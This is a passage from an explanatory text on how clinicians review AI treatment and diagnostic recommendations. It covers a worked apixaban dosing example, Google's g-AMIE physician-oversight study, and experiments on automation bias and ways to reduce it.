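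A second AI may catch errors that no written rule covers. Wu and colleagues found that LLMs' overall NOHARM scores were 2.6 percentage points higher when they reviewed a different model's plan than when they reviewed their own, perhaps because different models make partly different mistakes. The gain depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some combinations did not help.

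## Reviewing a single recommendation

A second AI that reads the same patient record as the first will repeat any mistake in that record, and so will rule-based software. A human reviewer can do better by asking where a number came from and, if necessary, measuring it again. A full review of one treatment recommendation has seven steps:

1. Confirm the patient data the AI used.
2. Find the branch of the guideline that applies to this patient.
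3. Compare the recommended drug, dose and timing with that branch.
4. Check for contraindications (reasons the patient should not have the drug) and for interactions with other drugs.
5. Look for anything the recommendation leaves out.
6. Accept, change, reject or escalate the recommendation.
7. Record the decision and the reason for it.

The order matters. A reviewer who starts from wrong data can do everything else correctly and still approve the wrong treatment.

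### A dose that depends on an old weight

Take a woman of 82 with atrial fibrillation, who needs a blood thinner to lower her risk of stroke. An AI recommends apixaban, 5 mg twice daily. (The patient is invented, but the dosing rules are real.) The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, revised in April 2025, gives 5 mg twice daily as the dose for most patients with her condition. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria:

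- age 80 or over
- weight 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more (creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly).

According to the AI's summary, she is 82, weighs 66 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL. With those values, she meets only the age criterion, so 5 mg is the right dose. A reviewer who compares this summary with the label will find no error and approve the recommendation.

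But the 66 kg is an old measurement. She now weighs 58 kg, so she meets two criteria and should get 2.5 mg. The AI applied the rule correctly but used an outdated weight, so it recommended double the correct dose of a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

To catch the error, the reviewer has to notice how old the weight measurement is. Checking the AI's figure against the record would not expose the error, because the record also lists 66 kg. A well-designed screen would show the date of the data beside each criterion, as in the table below, which uses illustrative dates.

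| Criterion | Value the AI used | Source | Criterion met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | 82 | Date of birth | Yes |
| Weight 60 kg or less | 66 kg | Clinic visit 14 months ago | No |
| Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.1 mg/dL | Blood test last week | No |

The patient already meets the age criterion, so meeting either of the other two would halve her dose. Her creatinine is recent, but her weight was recorded more than a year ago and was only 6 kg above the limit, so someone should weigh her. If the patient were a 50-year-old man with the same weight and creatinine, the reviewer could reasonably skip the new weight, because he would meet at most one criterion and his dose would stay the same.

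Missing units can also mislead a reviewer. Pfizer's apixaban label uses the same three criteria but also gives the creatinine limit as 133 micromoles per litre. The woman's result is about 97 in those units, which is below the limit, but if the unit were missing, 97 would look far above the limit of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre.

She has lost 8 kg, or 12% of her body weight. The dosing rule doesn't cover the reason for the loss, but if she was not trying to lose weight, her physician should look into it.

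### Finding the branch and comparing the dose

A guideline helps the physician decide whether the patient needs a blood thinner and which one, while the label gives the dose for each use. The two-out-of-three rule applies only to atrial fibrillation. For a clot in her leg, the label's apixaban dose would be 10 mg twice daily for seven days and then 5 mg twice daily, with no reduction for age or weight. A reviewer who remembered the rule but not its scope might cut that dose and undertreat the clot.

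The reviewer should therefore confirm why the patient is taking apixaban before judging the dose. If it is for atrial fibrillation, the reviewer should also check whether she has an artificial heart valve. The label does not recommend apixaban for people with artificial valves, because no one has established that it is safe and effective for them.

To compare the dose, the reviewer applies the criteria as written. The woman's kidneys clear about 36 mL of blood a minute, well below normal, according to a common formula that uses age, weight and creatinine. Doctors use that figure to dose some other blood thinners, but the apixaban rule for atrial fibrillation uses the creatinine level itself. Hers is below 1.5, so she does not meet the third criterion even though her kidneys are weak.

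The rule can also prevent a mistaken override. If she did weigh 66 kg, a cautious physician might still lower the dose because she is 82 and looks frail. But she would meet only one criterion, and the lower dose could protect her less against a stroke. The physician would need a better reason than her age, which the rule already takes into account.

Timing matters most when a patient changes drugs or needs an operation. If the woman is switching from warfarin, an older blood thinner, she should stop taking it, then wait to start apixaban until her INR, a measure of clotting, is below 2.0. "Start apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" would give the right drug and dose but could still be dangerous if she took the first tablet while the warfarin was fully active. According to the label, patients should stop apixaban at least 48 hours before surgery with a moderate or high risk of bleeding, or at least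 24 hours before if the risk is low.

### Contraindications, interactions and omissions

The label lists two contraindications to apixaban: active bleeding caused by disease or injury, and a previous severe allergic reaction to the drug. It also advises against apixaban in patients with severe liver disease or one form of antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder. Comparing doses would not reveal any of these problems.

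The old weight can also lead to a mistake about drug interactions, because these can depend on the dose. Suppose the woman also takes itraconazole, an antifungal drug that raises the level of apixaban in the blood. The label's advice is to halve the apixaban dose for a patient on 5 mg twice daily, but to avoid the combination for a patient already on 2.5 mg.

Using the old weight, the AI would start from 5 mg, halve it because of the antifungal and recommend 2.5 mg. At her true weight, 2.5 mg is the dose she should take if she were not on itraconazole, but because she is, the label advises against taking the two drugs together. A reviewer who knew her weight and checked only the final dose would see the expected number and approve the combination.

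Omissions were the most common severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark. To find them, it helps to start from the patient's medication list and the apixaban label instead of reading the AI's text for gaps. Aspirin, ibuprofen and SSRIs (a common class of antidepressants) would each add to her risk of bleeding, so if she already takes any of them, the AI's recommendation should say whether to continue it. She also needs to know the signs of blood loss and that stopping apixaban early raises the risk of a clot.

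### Deciding and recording why

In this case the reviewer should change the dose to 2.5 mg and check the new order as they did the old one before signing. If the woman has active bleeding, the reviewer should reject the recommendation. Reviewers should escalate decisions that they lack the knowledge or authority to make. For example, if she needs both a blood thinner and itraconazole, a pharmacist or infection specialist may know whether another antifungal would work.

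Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to do something about it. A nurse who notices the old weight but can only approve or decline the order lacks that control. Declining would stop the overdose but leave the woman without a blood thinner until someone else wrote a new order.

The record of the decision can be short: "Weight 58 kg today, record showed 66 kg from 14 months ago. Meets age and weight criteria. Changed to 2.5 mg twice daily." Anyone who later studies the AI's errors can then see the cause as well as the correction. Here the cause was an outdated weight, so the hospital needs a better way to keep weights current, and retraining the AI to follow the dosing rule would not help. The reviewer should also correct the weight in the patient's record, or the next recommendation will repeat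 the error.

A short note, such as "weight confirmed today", is worth writing even when the reviewer accepts the recommendation. Without one, nobody can later tell a careful approval from a hasty one.

### Google's review interface

In the apixaban case, the reviewer joins a patient's care after someone else has collected the facts. Google researchers built and tested a system in which this is the physician's normal role. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE, the conversational AI from the clinic study described earlier, so that it could interview patients but not advise them. They call this version g-AMIE, for "guardrailed" AMIE.

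g-AMIE interviews the patient by text chat. It first asks about symptoms, medical history and medication, then asks further questions to distinguish between the likeliest diagnoses. At the end it summarises what it has learned and invites the patient to correct it. A separate AI component screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individualised medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or a recommendation for managing the condition tailored to that patient. When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss possible causes.

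Another component then writes a SOAP note, a format doctors have used for decades. It has four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and what to do next (plan). The component also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps, which remain preliminary until a physician approves them.

The physician reviews all this in a "clinician cockpit", an interface that ten outpatient physicians helped the team design. The full transcript of the conversation is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation with the patient.

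Having the transcript beside the note lets the physician check the AI's summary against what the patient wrote. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely in its note. The reasoning would have seemed sound to a physician who read only the note. However, the transcript would have revealed the apixaban error only if the woman had mentioned her current weight.

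Because the patient has received no advice yet, the physician can do the review at any convenient time. Some services for real patients give advice during the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues describe one, a chatbot called Mo from the French health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. This limits how long a bad answer can go uncorrected, but a physician has to be available whenever patients are chatting. K Health's arrangement is closer to g-AMIE's. A chatbot interviews the patient and suggests treatments, and a clinician reviews the transcript, talks to the patient and approves any prescription.

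### How the g-AMIE study worked

Vedadi and colleagues studied how well physicians could oversee g-AMIE, compared with overseeing people who did the same job. They used 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. Half of the cases involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician assistants to handle on their own, and the rest did not.

For each case, an actor chatted once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision. The 20 physicians, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants also had to withhold advice, write a note and draft a message.

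Twenty physicians with more experience, a median of 12 years in practice, then reviewed the notes in the cockpit. They did not know whether an AI or a person had written each note, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Finally, 19 other physicians, who had the correct answers to each case, judged the notes and messages before and after editing. This comparison is the most valuable part of the study for assessing review because it shows what the overseeing physicians added.

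| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which raters found no individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Drafted message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE did best or nearly best on every row. It also asked about 64% of the warning signs that the case writers considered important, while neither group of clinicians reached 52%. Its advantage was much smaller in planning what to do next. An automated grader found that g-AMIE's plans contained 38.5% of the next steps the case writers had listed, compared with 33% to 34% for the clinicians. So even the best plans left out most of the listed steps, although some of those steps may have been optional.

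The comparison with clinicians is not a fair test of their ability, because they had to interview patients by typing and withhold the advice they would normally give, without being trained to do so. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Google Research's own summary of the study, gives the same caution and explains that the workflow was designed around the strengths of AI systems.

### Most messages accepted, few diagnoses improved

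The overseeing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases (93.3%), sometimes after editing it. But independent physician raters considered the overseeing physician's decision appropriate in only half of the cases. In another 43.3% they thought the physician had not edited the message properly, and in the remaining 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. A hospital that saw only the acceptance rate would not know about these objections.

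Editing did little for the diagnoses. Converted from percentages to cases, the raters' judgements of the edited diagnoses were as follows:

| Effect of the edits on g-AMIE's diagnostic quality | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 4 | 6.7% |
| No change | 43 | 71.7% |
| Reduced | 13 | 21.7% |

The edits failed to improve diagnostic quality in 93.3% of cases, and they reduced it about three times as often as they improved it (13 cases to 4). If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time. This suggests that the edits do more harm than good, but 60 cases are too few to be sure.

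The raters scored diagnoses on a scale of quality, so these figures do not give a catch rate or a false override rate. A reduction in score could mean that a good list of possible diagnoses became slightly less good, and the patient's treatment might not have changed. The results still fit the break-even arithmetic, because edits helped more often where the first diagnoses were weaker. Edits improved the diagnoses of the early-career physicians in 12 of 60 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10.

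Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this could partly be regression to the mean. If g-AMIE's first scores were high partly by luck, and the clinicians' were low partly by luck, then g-AMIE's second scores would tend to be lower and the clinicians' higher, whatever the reviewers did. The study can't separate this from a real effect of editing.

Editing g-AMIE's treatment plans tended to make the choice of tests worse and the arrangements for follow-up better, with no statistically significant improvement in the plans overall. This result is more relevant than the striking figures on diagnosis when deciding whether to have physicians review treatment plans.

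### Why the edits may have looked worse than they were

The overseeing physicians' edits were useful at least some of the time. According to the researchers' own reading of the edits, the physicians reliably corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. They also often added urgent referrals or tests, or warnings about when to seek help. Such additions could save a patient's life without improving the diagnosis score.

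Other edits were more about style. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians', and reviewers often cut its explanation of why it favoured one diagnosis over another. A busy colleague might prefer the shorter note, but a rater looking for sound reasoning might score it lower. In interviews, the reviewers described editing for different readers, including the patient, the next doctor and whoever would handle the billing. Reviewers and raters may therefore have disagreed about what the note was for.

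The cockpit may have contributed. The physicians could request a follow-up consultation but could not ask the patient a quick question, and they told the researchers that they wanted more ways to make contact or escalate a case. In the apixaban example, a physician who suspected that the weight was out of date would have to book another appointment to get a new one, and might well approve the dose instead.

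None of them had training in reviewing AI-written notes either. Vedadi and colleagues expect that physicians more familiar with the system would do better, so they regard the combined results as a lower bound. That is reasonable for mistakes caused by an unfamiliar interface, but less convincing for cases in which a competent physician preferred a worse diagnosis, because practice with the software would not necessarily change their medical opinion.

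These explanations do not fully excuse the reviewers. The raters had the correct answers and still judged 26 of the 60 messages badly edited. Some of that may be ordinary disagreement between doctors, as in the MYCIN test, but a safeguard that leaves other physicians dissatisfied so often needs improvement.

The study has other limits, most of which Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. The patients were actors following scripts, the cases had known answers, and nobody could examine the patients or hear their tone of voice. The 60 cases were not a sample of the cases seen in a clinic, and the workflow did not copy any existing form of supervision. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work and employed all the authors. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old, and a newer model would probably write better drafts.

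### How much time review saved

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text chat. The time for full consultations comes from an earlier AMIE study with different physicians, so the comparison is approximate. Typed consultations may also take longer than spoken ones, so the time saved over an ordinary appointment may be smaller.

The 40% saving also leaves out any consultation needed after the review. In four of the 60 cases, the physician did not accept the message, so the patient would also have needed one. If each of these took as long as a full text consultation, the saving would fall from 40% to about 33%. It would fall further if physicians had sent back more of the cases that the raters thought they had handled badly.

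Physicians spent slightly longer reviewing g-AMIE's notes than the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were longer. They still preferred overseeing g-AMIE and rated the experience as fair or better in 80% of cases, but in interviews they described reading and editing the notes as hard work. Shorter notes might help if they kept the facts the recommendation depended on. A note on apixaban, for example, would keep the patient's weight and the date it was recorded, and drop a paragraph on the general benefits of blood thinners.

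### Real patients

The clinic study of AMIE described earlier took place in Boston from April to November 2025, with 100 patients who had booked urgent care appointments. In *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, Schaekermann (2026) announced its publication in The Lancet in October 2026. The study had more human oversight than the g-AMIE experiment. A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the AI might cause harm.

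No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but some did step in. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* reports three such cases. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected the date of a past surgery that AMIE had placed in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations. A count of safety stops alone would not include any of these interventions.

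The study also shows that a review can easily fail to happen. The researchers sent each patient's transcript and a summary to the physician before the appointment. In 16 (27%) of the 60 surveys that physicians returned, they said they had no chance to read either. Physicians did not return surveys for the other 38 patients, so the true share across all 98 patients could be anywhere from 16% to 55%.

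Part of the reason was that the AI was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to email the transcripts, and some physicians disliked reviewing a patient at one time and preparing for the appointment at another. More physicians would probably read the transcript if it appeared in the patient's record while they were preparing for the visit. Since the AI was only helping with preparation, a physician who had not read its summary could still ask the patient everything in person. In an arrangement like g-AMIE's, where no appointment follows, a physician who approved a note without reading it would leave the patient with no check.

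The physicians who did read the material found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 cases, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, they described spending less of the visit gathering information and more of it verifying what they had been given. Verifying the information is the first step of the review procedure, and the patient was there to help.

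In the study's exploratory analysis, AMIE's confidence rose as each conversation went on, whether or not AMIE was heading towards the right diagnosis, and did not predict its accuracy. Showing a confidence score beside each recommendation on a review screen would therefore not have helped physicians choose which ones to check. The researchers also doubted that reading the AI's reasoning would improve physicians' diagnoses, and they withheld it partly because it was too long to read before a visit.

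In the Boston study, AMIE wrote a treatment plan for each patient, but neither the patient nor the physician saw it, so the study did not test whether physicians can safely approve an AI's plans. The study had no comparison group and excluded pregnant patients, people seeking help for mental health problems and anyone who needed emergency care. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed how they used the AI.

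Google and the American healthcare company Included Health are working on a larger trial, a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care, which will have the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. Google Research announced the study in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* and still described it as ongoing in August 2026, in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. Separately, Included Health (2026) reported that it had piloted an AI assistant that answers patients' routine health questions, with clinicians overseeing it and taking over when necessary. Answering routine questions is easier to supervise than prescribing, so the pilot's results may not carry over to treatment plans.

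## When reviewers accept wrong advice

A physician can have the full record, the guideline and enough time, and still approve a wrong recommendation because an AI made it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of this automation bias. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. A physician who weighs the 82-year-old woman at 58 kg and still signs for 5 mg of apixaban has made this error. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt any action. An example is overlooking the woman's antifungal drug because the AI's note left it out.

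Automation bias does not explain every missed error, because physicians would have made some of the same mistakes alone. To measure the bias, an experiment has to compare decisions made with wrong advice to decisions made without advice, and several of the best-known experiments do not include that comparison.

### Mammograms with false labels

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an influential experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on the standard BI-RADS scale. The researchers chose a suggested category to show beside each image, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

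| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Neither column shows how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion, so part of each gap may be there because correct suggestions raised their accuracy.

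In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the result is worrying for treatment review because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions. A reviewer who searches less carefully where the AI flags nothing would miss many of them.

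### Flawed advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Qazi's research group in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered written recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which calls the danger of plausible-sounding errors a "fluency trap".

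Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

The 11.6-point gap in reasoning scores is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. Part of that gap probably comes from correct advice helping the comparison group, rather than from automation bias, but the trial had no group working without AI to separate the two effects. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training made any difference.

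A 2023 study in the journal *JAMA* tested how accurately about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants judged, with and without AI predictions, whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They were right 73% of the time alone and 61.7% of the time when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Predictions from an unbiased model raised accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. On those figures, showing AI predictions would improve accuracy overall only if fewer than about one in five came from the biased model.

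### Treatment decisions

Those experiments tested diagnosis, while *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested treatment plans in six sepsis cases, three with good advice and three with poor advice. One version of the AI listed plans to consider. When the list was good, the share of clinicians choosing a listed plan rose from 29.7% without AI to 57.2%. Most clinicians resisted the poor list, but the share choosing a plan from it still rose from 1.8% to 17.8%.

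Another version listed plans to avoid. Correct warnings against poor plans had no detectable effect, because only about 5% of clinicians would have chosen those plans without a warning. When the list wrongly included a good plan, the share of clinicians choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Warnings might do more good in cases where clinicians are more likely to choose a bad plan.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested whether clinicians would accept or reject an LLM's advice. The 68 participants, 59 registered nurses and nine physicians, each judged 21 invented cases that came with an LLM's diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were intentionally wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and won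 or lost points.

Reviewers accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%). If rejecting a wrong recommendation had always led to the right treatment, and rejecting a right one had always led to a worse treatment, then by the break-even formula this review would be worthwhile only for an AI with an error rate above about 25%.

Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than their trust in correct ones on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors. But they often did not reject the wrong ones. A hospital that surveyed its staff about their trust in an AI would therefore learn little about how many of the AI's errors they catch.

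In their pilot, Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate for wrong advice could be as high as 54%. Most participants were nurses, whose work includes assessment and monitoring, and the study did not test whether they could diagnose or prescribe independently. Physicians might have done better, but only nine took part, which is too few to tell.

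### When the results contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether automation bias fades as physicians see how their patients fare, in two experiments with an invented disease and drug. An AI had supposedly sorted 60 patients into 30 who were highly sensitive to the drug and 30 who were not. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. The drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups, so the AI's sorting was worthless.

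In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
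| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a working drug from 44% of the patients with the less favourable label. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. A physician who only counted recoveries would think the AI had been right, although the difference came from the physician's own treatment decisions. The physician could detect the mistake only by comparing treated patients across the two groups.

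Seven in ten patients treated with the useless drug recovered, which looks impressive unless one compares them with the untreated patients. Physicians left only about six or seven of 30 patients untreated in the "highly sensitive" group, so they had little to compare. They left far more untreated in the other group, about 19 of 30, and still rated the drug at 47.

Neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinions of this AI's reliability made a detectable difference to treatment in the first experiment, so choosing sceptical reviewers may not solve the problem.

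Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. Physicians knew only the label about each patient, so following it at first was reasonable. They were not told whether the AI had been validated, and they might have given the results more weight if the AI had been described as "experimental". In practice, physicians know much more about each patient, but they also wait weeks or months to learn whether a treatment worked, and often never find out.

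### Why reviewers go along

Fluent wording may lead reviewers to accept wrong advice, since an LLM can state a wrong dose as confidently as a right one. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because Dratsch's radiologists saw only a category and still followed it. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary tendency to take advice when unsure.

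In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians reviewed an AI's treatment recommendations for sepsis, and some deferred to it mainly when they felt uncertain. One said of a difficult patient, "I think it's fine. We can do what the AI recommends." The same clinician confidently dismissed a drug dose for another patient. Deferring when unsure makes sense if the AI is more reliable in those cases, but cases that are difficult for clinicians may be difficult for the AI too.

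AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality research, lists time pressure and heavy workload among the conditions that encourage automation bias, but the evidence is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a judgement that had been on the right side of a clinical threshold. Time pressure did not change that percentage, but the resulting estimates were less accurate. The sample was too small for the planned statistical tests, so the study can't rule out an effect on how often this happened.

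Checking and correcting advice also takes effort. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's data labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. This is a particular problem for preliminary decisions, which take less effort to accept than to change.

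The effort of checking may also explain why AI has helped more with some medical tasks than others. In randomised trials of mammography and colonoscopy, AI support raised detection rates, and a physician could check each flag by looking at the marked spot. In a trial of complex written cases, access to GPT-4 did not measurably improve physicians' reasoning. Sánchez suggests that checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of those trials tested this hypothesis, but it fits treatment review well. A reviewer can verify a patient's weight quickly, but deciding whether a cancer plan suits a patient with three other illnesses can take as long as writing the plan.

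Responsibility may also become diffuse, with the physician assuming that the developer tested the AI and the developer assuming that the physician will catch its mistakes. The Veeva-hosted registration of Qazi's first trial lists this as a possible cause, along with fatigue and overconfidence in technology. The trial did not vary any of them, so it can't show which mattered.

Finally, people have less reason to check an AI that is usually right. AHRQ calls the resulting lapse in monitoring "automation complacency." Unlike the other causes, this complacency gets worse as the AI improves.

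Less experienced clinicians seem more likely to accept wrong advice, though not in every comparison. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment on breast imaging with 20 residents, those with more training were misled much less by wrong estimates. A hospital might therefore hesitate to assign review to its most junior staff, even though their time costs less.

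### What planted errors cannot show

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than any hospital would tolerate. Its suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases in Dratsch's study, half of the cases in Qazi's flawed set, and 11 of 21 cases in Choudhury's study. Researchers need many errors to learn anything from a few dozen participants, but reviewers who catch a given share of errors when the AI is wrong half the time may not catch the same share when it is wrong 1% of the time.

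The bias could be larger or smaller in practice than in experiments. Participants who repeatedly see errors, and learn that they were errors, may become more suspicious than a physician whose AI has been right for months, in which case the experiments would understate the bias. On the other hand, a physician with a real patient may take more care than a participant in an online survey, where accepting wrong advice harms no one. The physician can also examine the patient, call a colleague or wait for another test.

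The size of the effect also depends on which errors the researchers choose. A tenfold overdose is easier to spot than a plausible second-line drug, so researchers can get almost any catch rate by making the errors more or less obvious. Choudhury and colleagues had GPT-4 draft their cases from a 2010 medical textbook, and a physician checked them. Errors written this way may differ from those a current model makes on its own, which are often omissions.

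The better experiments show that wrong advice causes some clinicians to make worse decisions. Random assignment makes other explanations unlikely, and the result recurs across countries, specialties and kinds of AI. These experiments don't provide a catch rate that a hospital could put into the break-even formula. A hospital can get a closer estimate by planting errors in its own review queue.

Wrong advice can also do harm when an AI system improves accuracy overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with an LLM. Yet when a physician was right and the LLM was wrong, the physician switched to the wrong answer about 35% of the time. Reducing all reliance on the LLM could have prevented those mistakes and still left the physicians less accurate overall. The remedies below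 should therefore be judged by how they affect reviewers' responses to both right and wrong advice.

### Deciding before the AI answers

A physician who chooses a treatment before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians to make their own assessment first. The mock jurors described earlier were more lenient towards a radiologist who had done so.

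*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested whether it helps to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's, using a radiology task. Participants who did so agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. This protected them from bad advice but also made good advice less useful. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion, perhaps because they had already committed themselves. Deciding first did not make the task take longer.

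Experiments outside medicine found a similar trade-off. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that trainee teachers who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were harder to mislead, but warns that people may stick with their first answer when the AI's is better.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* shows the limits of this protection more precisely. Participants decided whether two faces belonged to the same person, and in one condition they saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their answer. When the AI was wrong, participants had answered correctly in 74% of cases and kept that answer 84% of the time, so they ended with the right answer in about 62% of cases. In about 12% of cases, they gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's advice. In the other 26%, they had made the same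 mistake as the AI, so they saw no conflicting advice that might have made them look again.

That is a serious limit in medicine, where a physician and an AI may both rely on the same outdated guideline or patient weight. Participants rarely disagreed with correct advice, but when they did, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time.

A trial with clinicians suggests that whether they should see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers depends on the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Physicians using ordinary resources scored 75%. Seeing the AI first gave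 a significant advantage of 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that mattered most for care.

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone averaged 87%. When an AI scores this well, relying on it more will tend to raise physicians' scores. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is more likely to help where the AI is weaker, or where following wrong advice could kill the patient. Even in this study, when physicians answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

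### Explanations and citations

The *JAMA* study tested whether showing clinicians the biased model's reasoning would make them less likely to follow its wrong advice. One of the model's biases was to predict heart failure in overweight patients, and the explanation showed that it had relied on body fat in the image, which should have made clinicians suspicious. Accuracy was 11.3 points below the unaided level without explanations and 9.1 points below with them, so explanations recovered about a fifth of the loss. They also seemed to help when the model was unbiased, raising the gain from 2.9 to 4.4 points.

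An LLM's explanation may be even less useful as a warning, because it is itself persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Citations seem easier to check, but physicians may take them as a reason not to check. In the 46-physician study, citations went with higher acceptance of all the LLM's advice:

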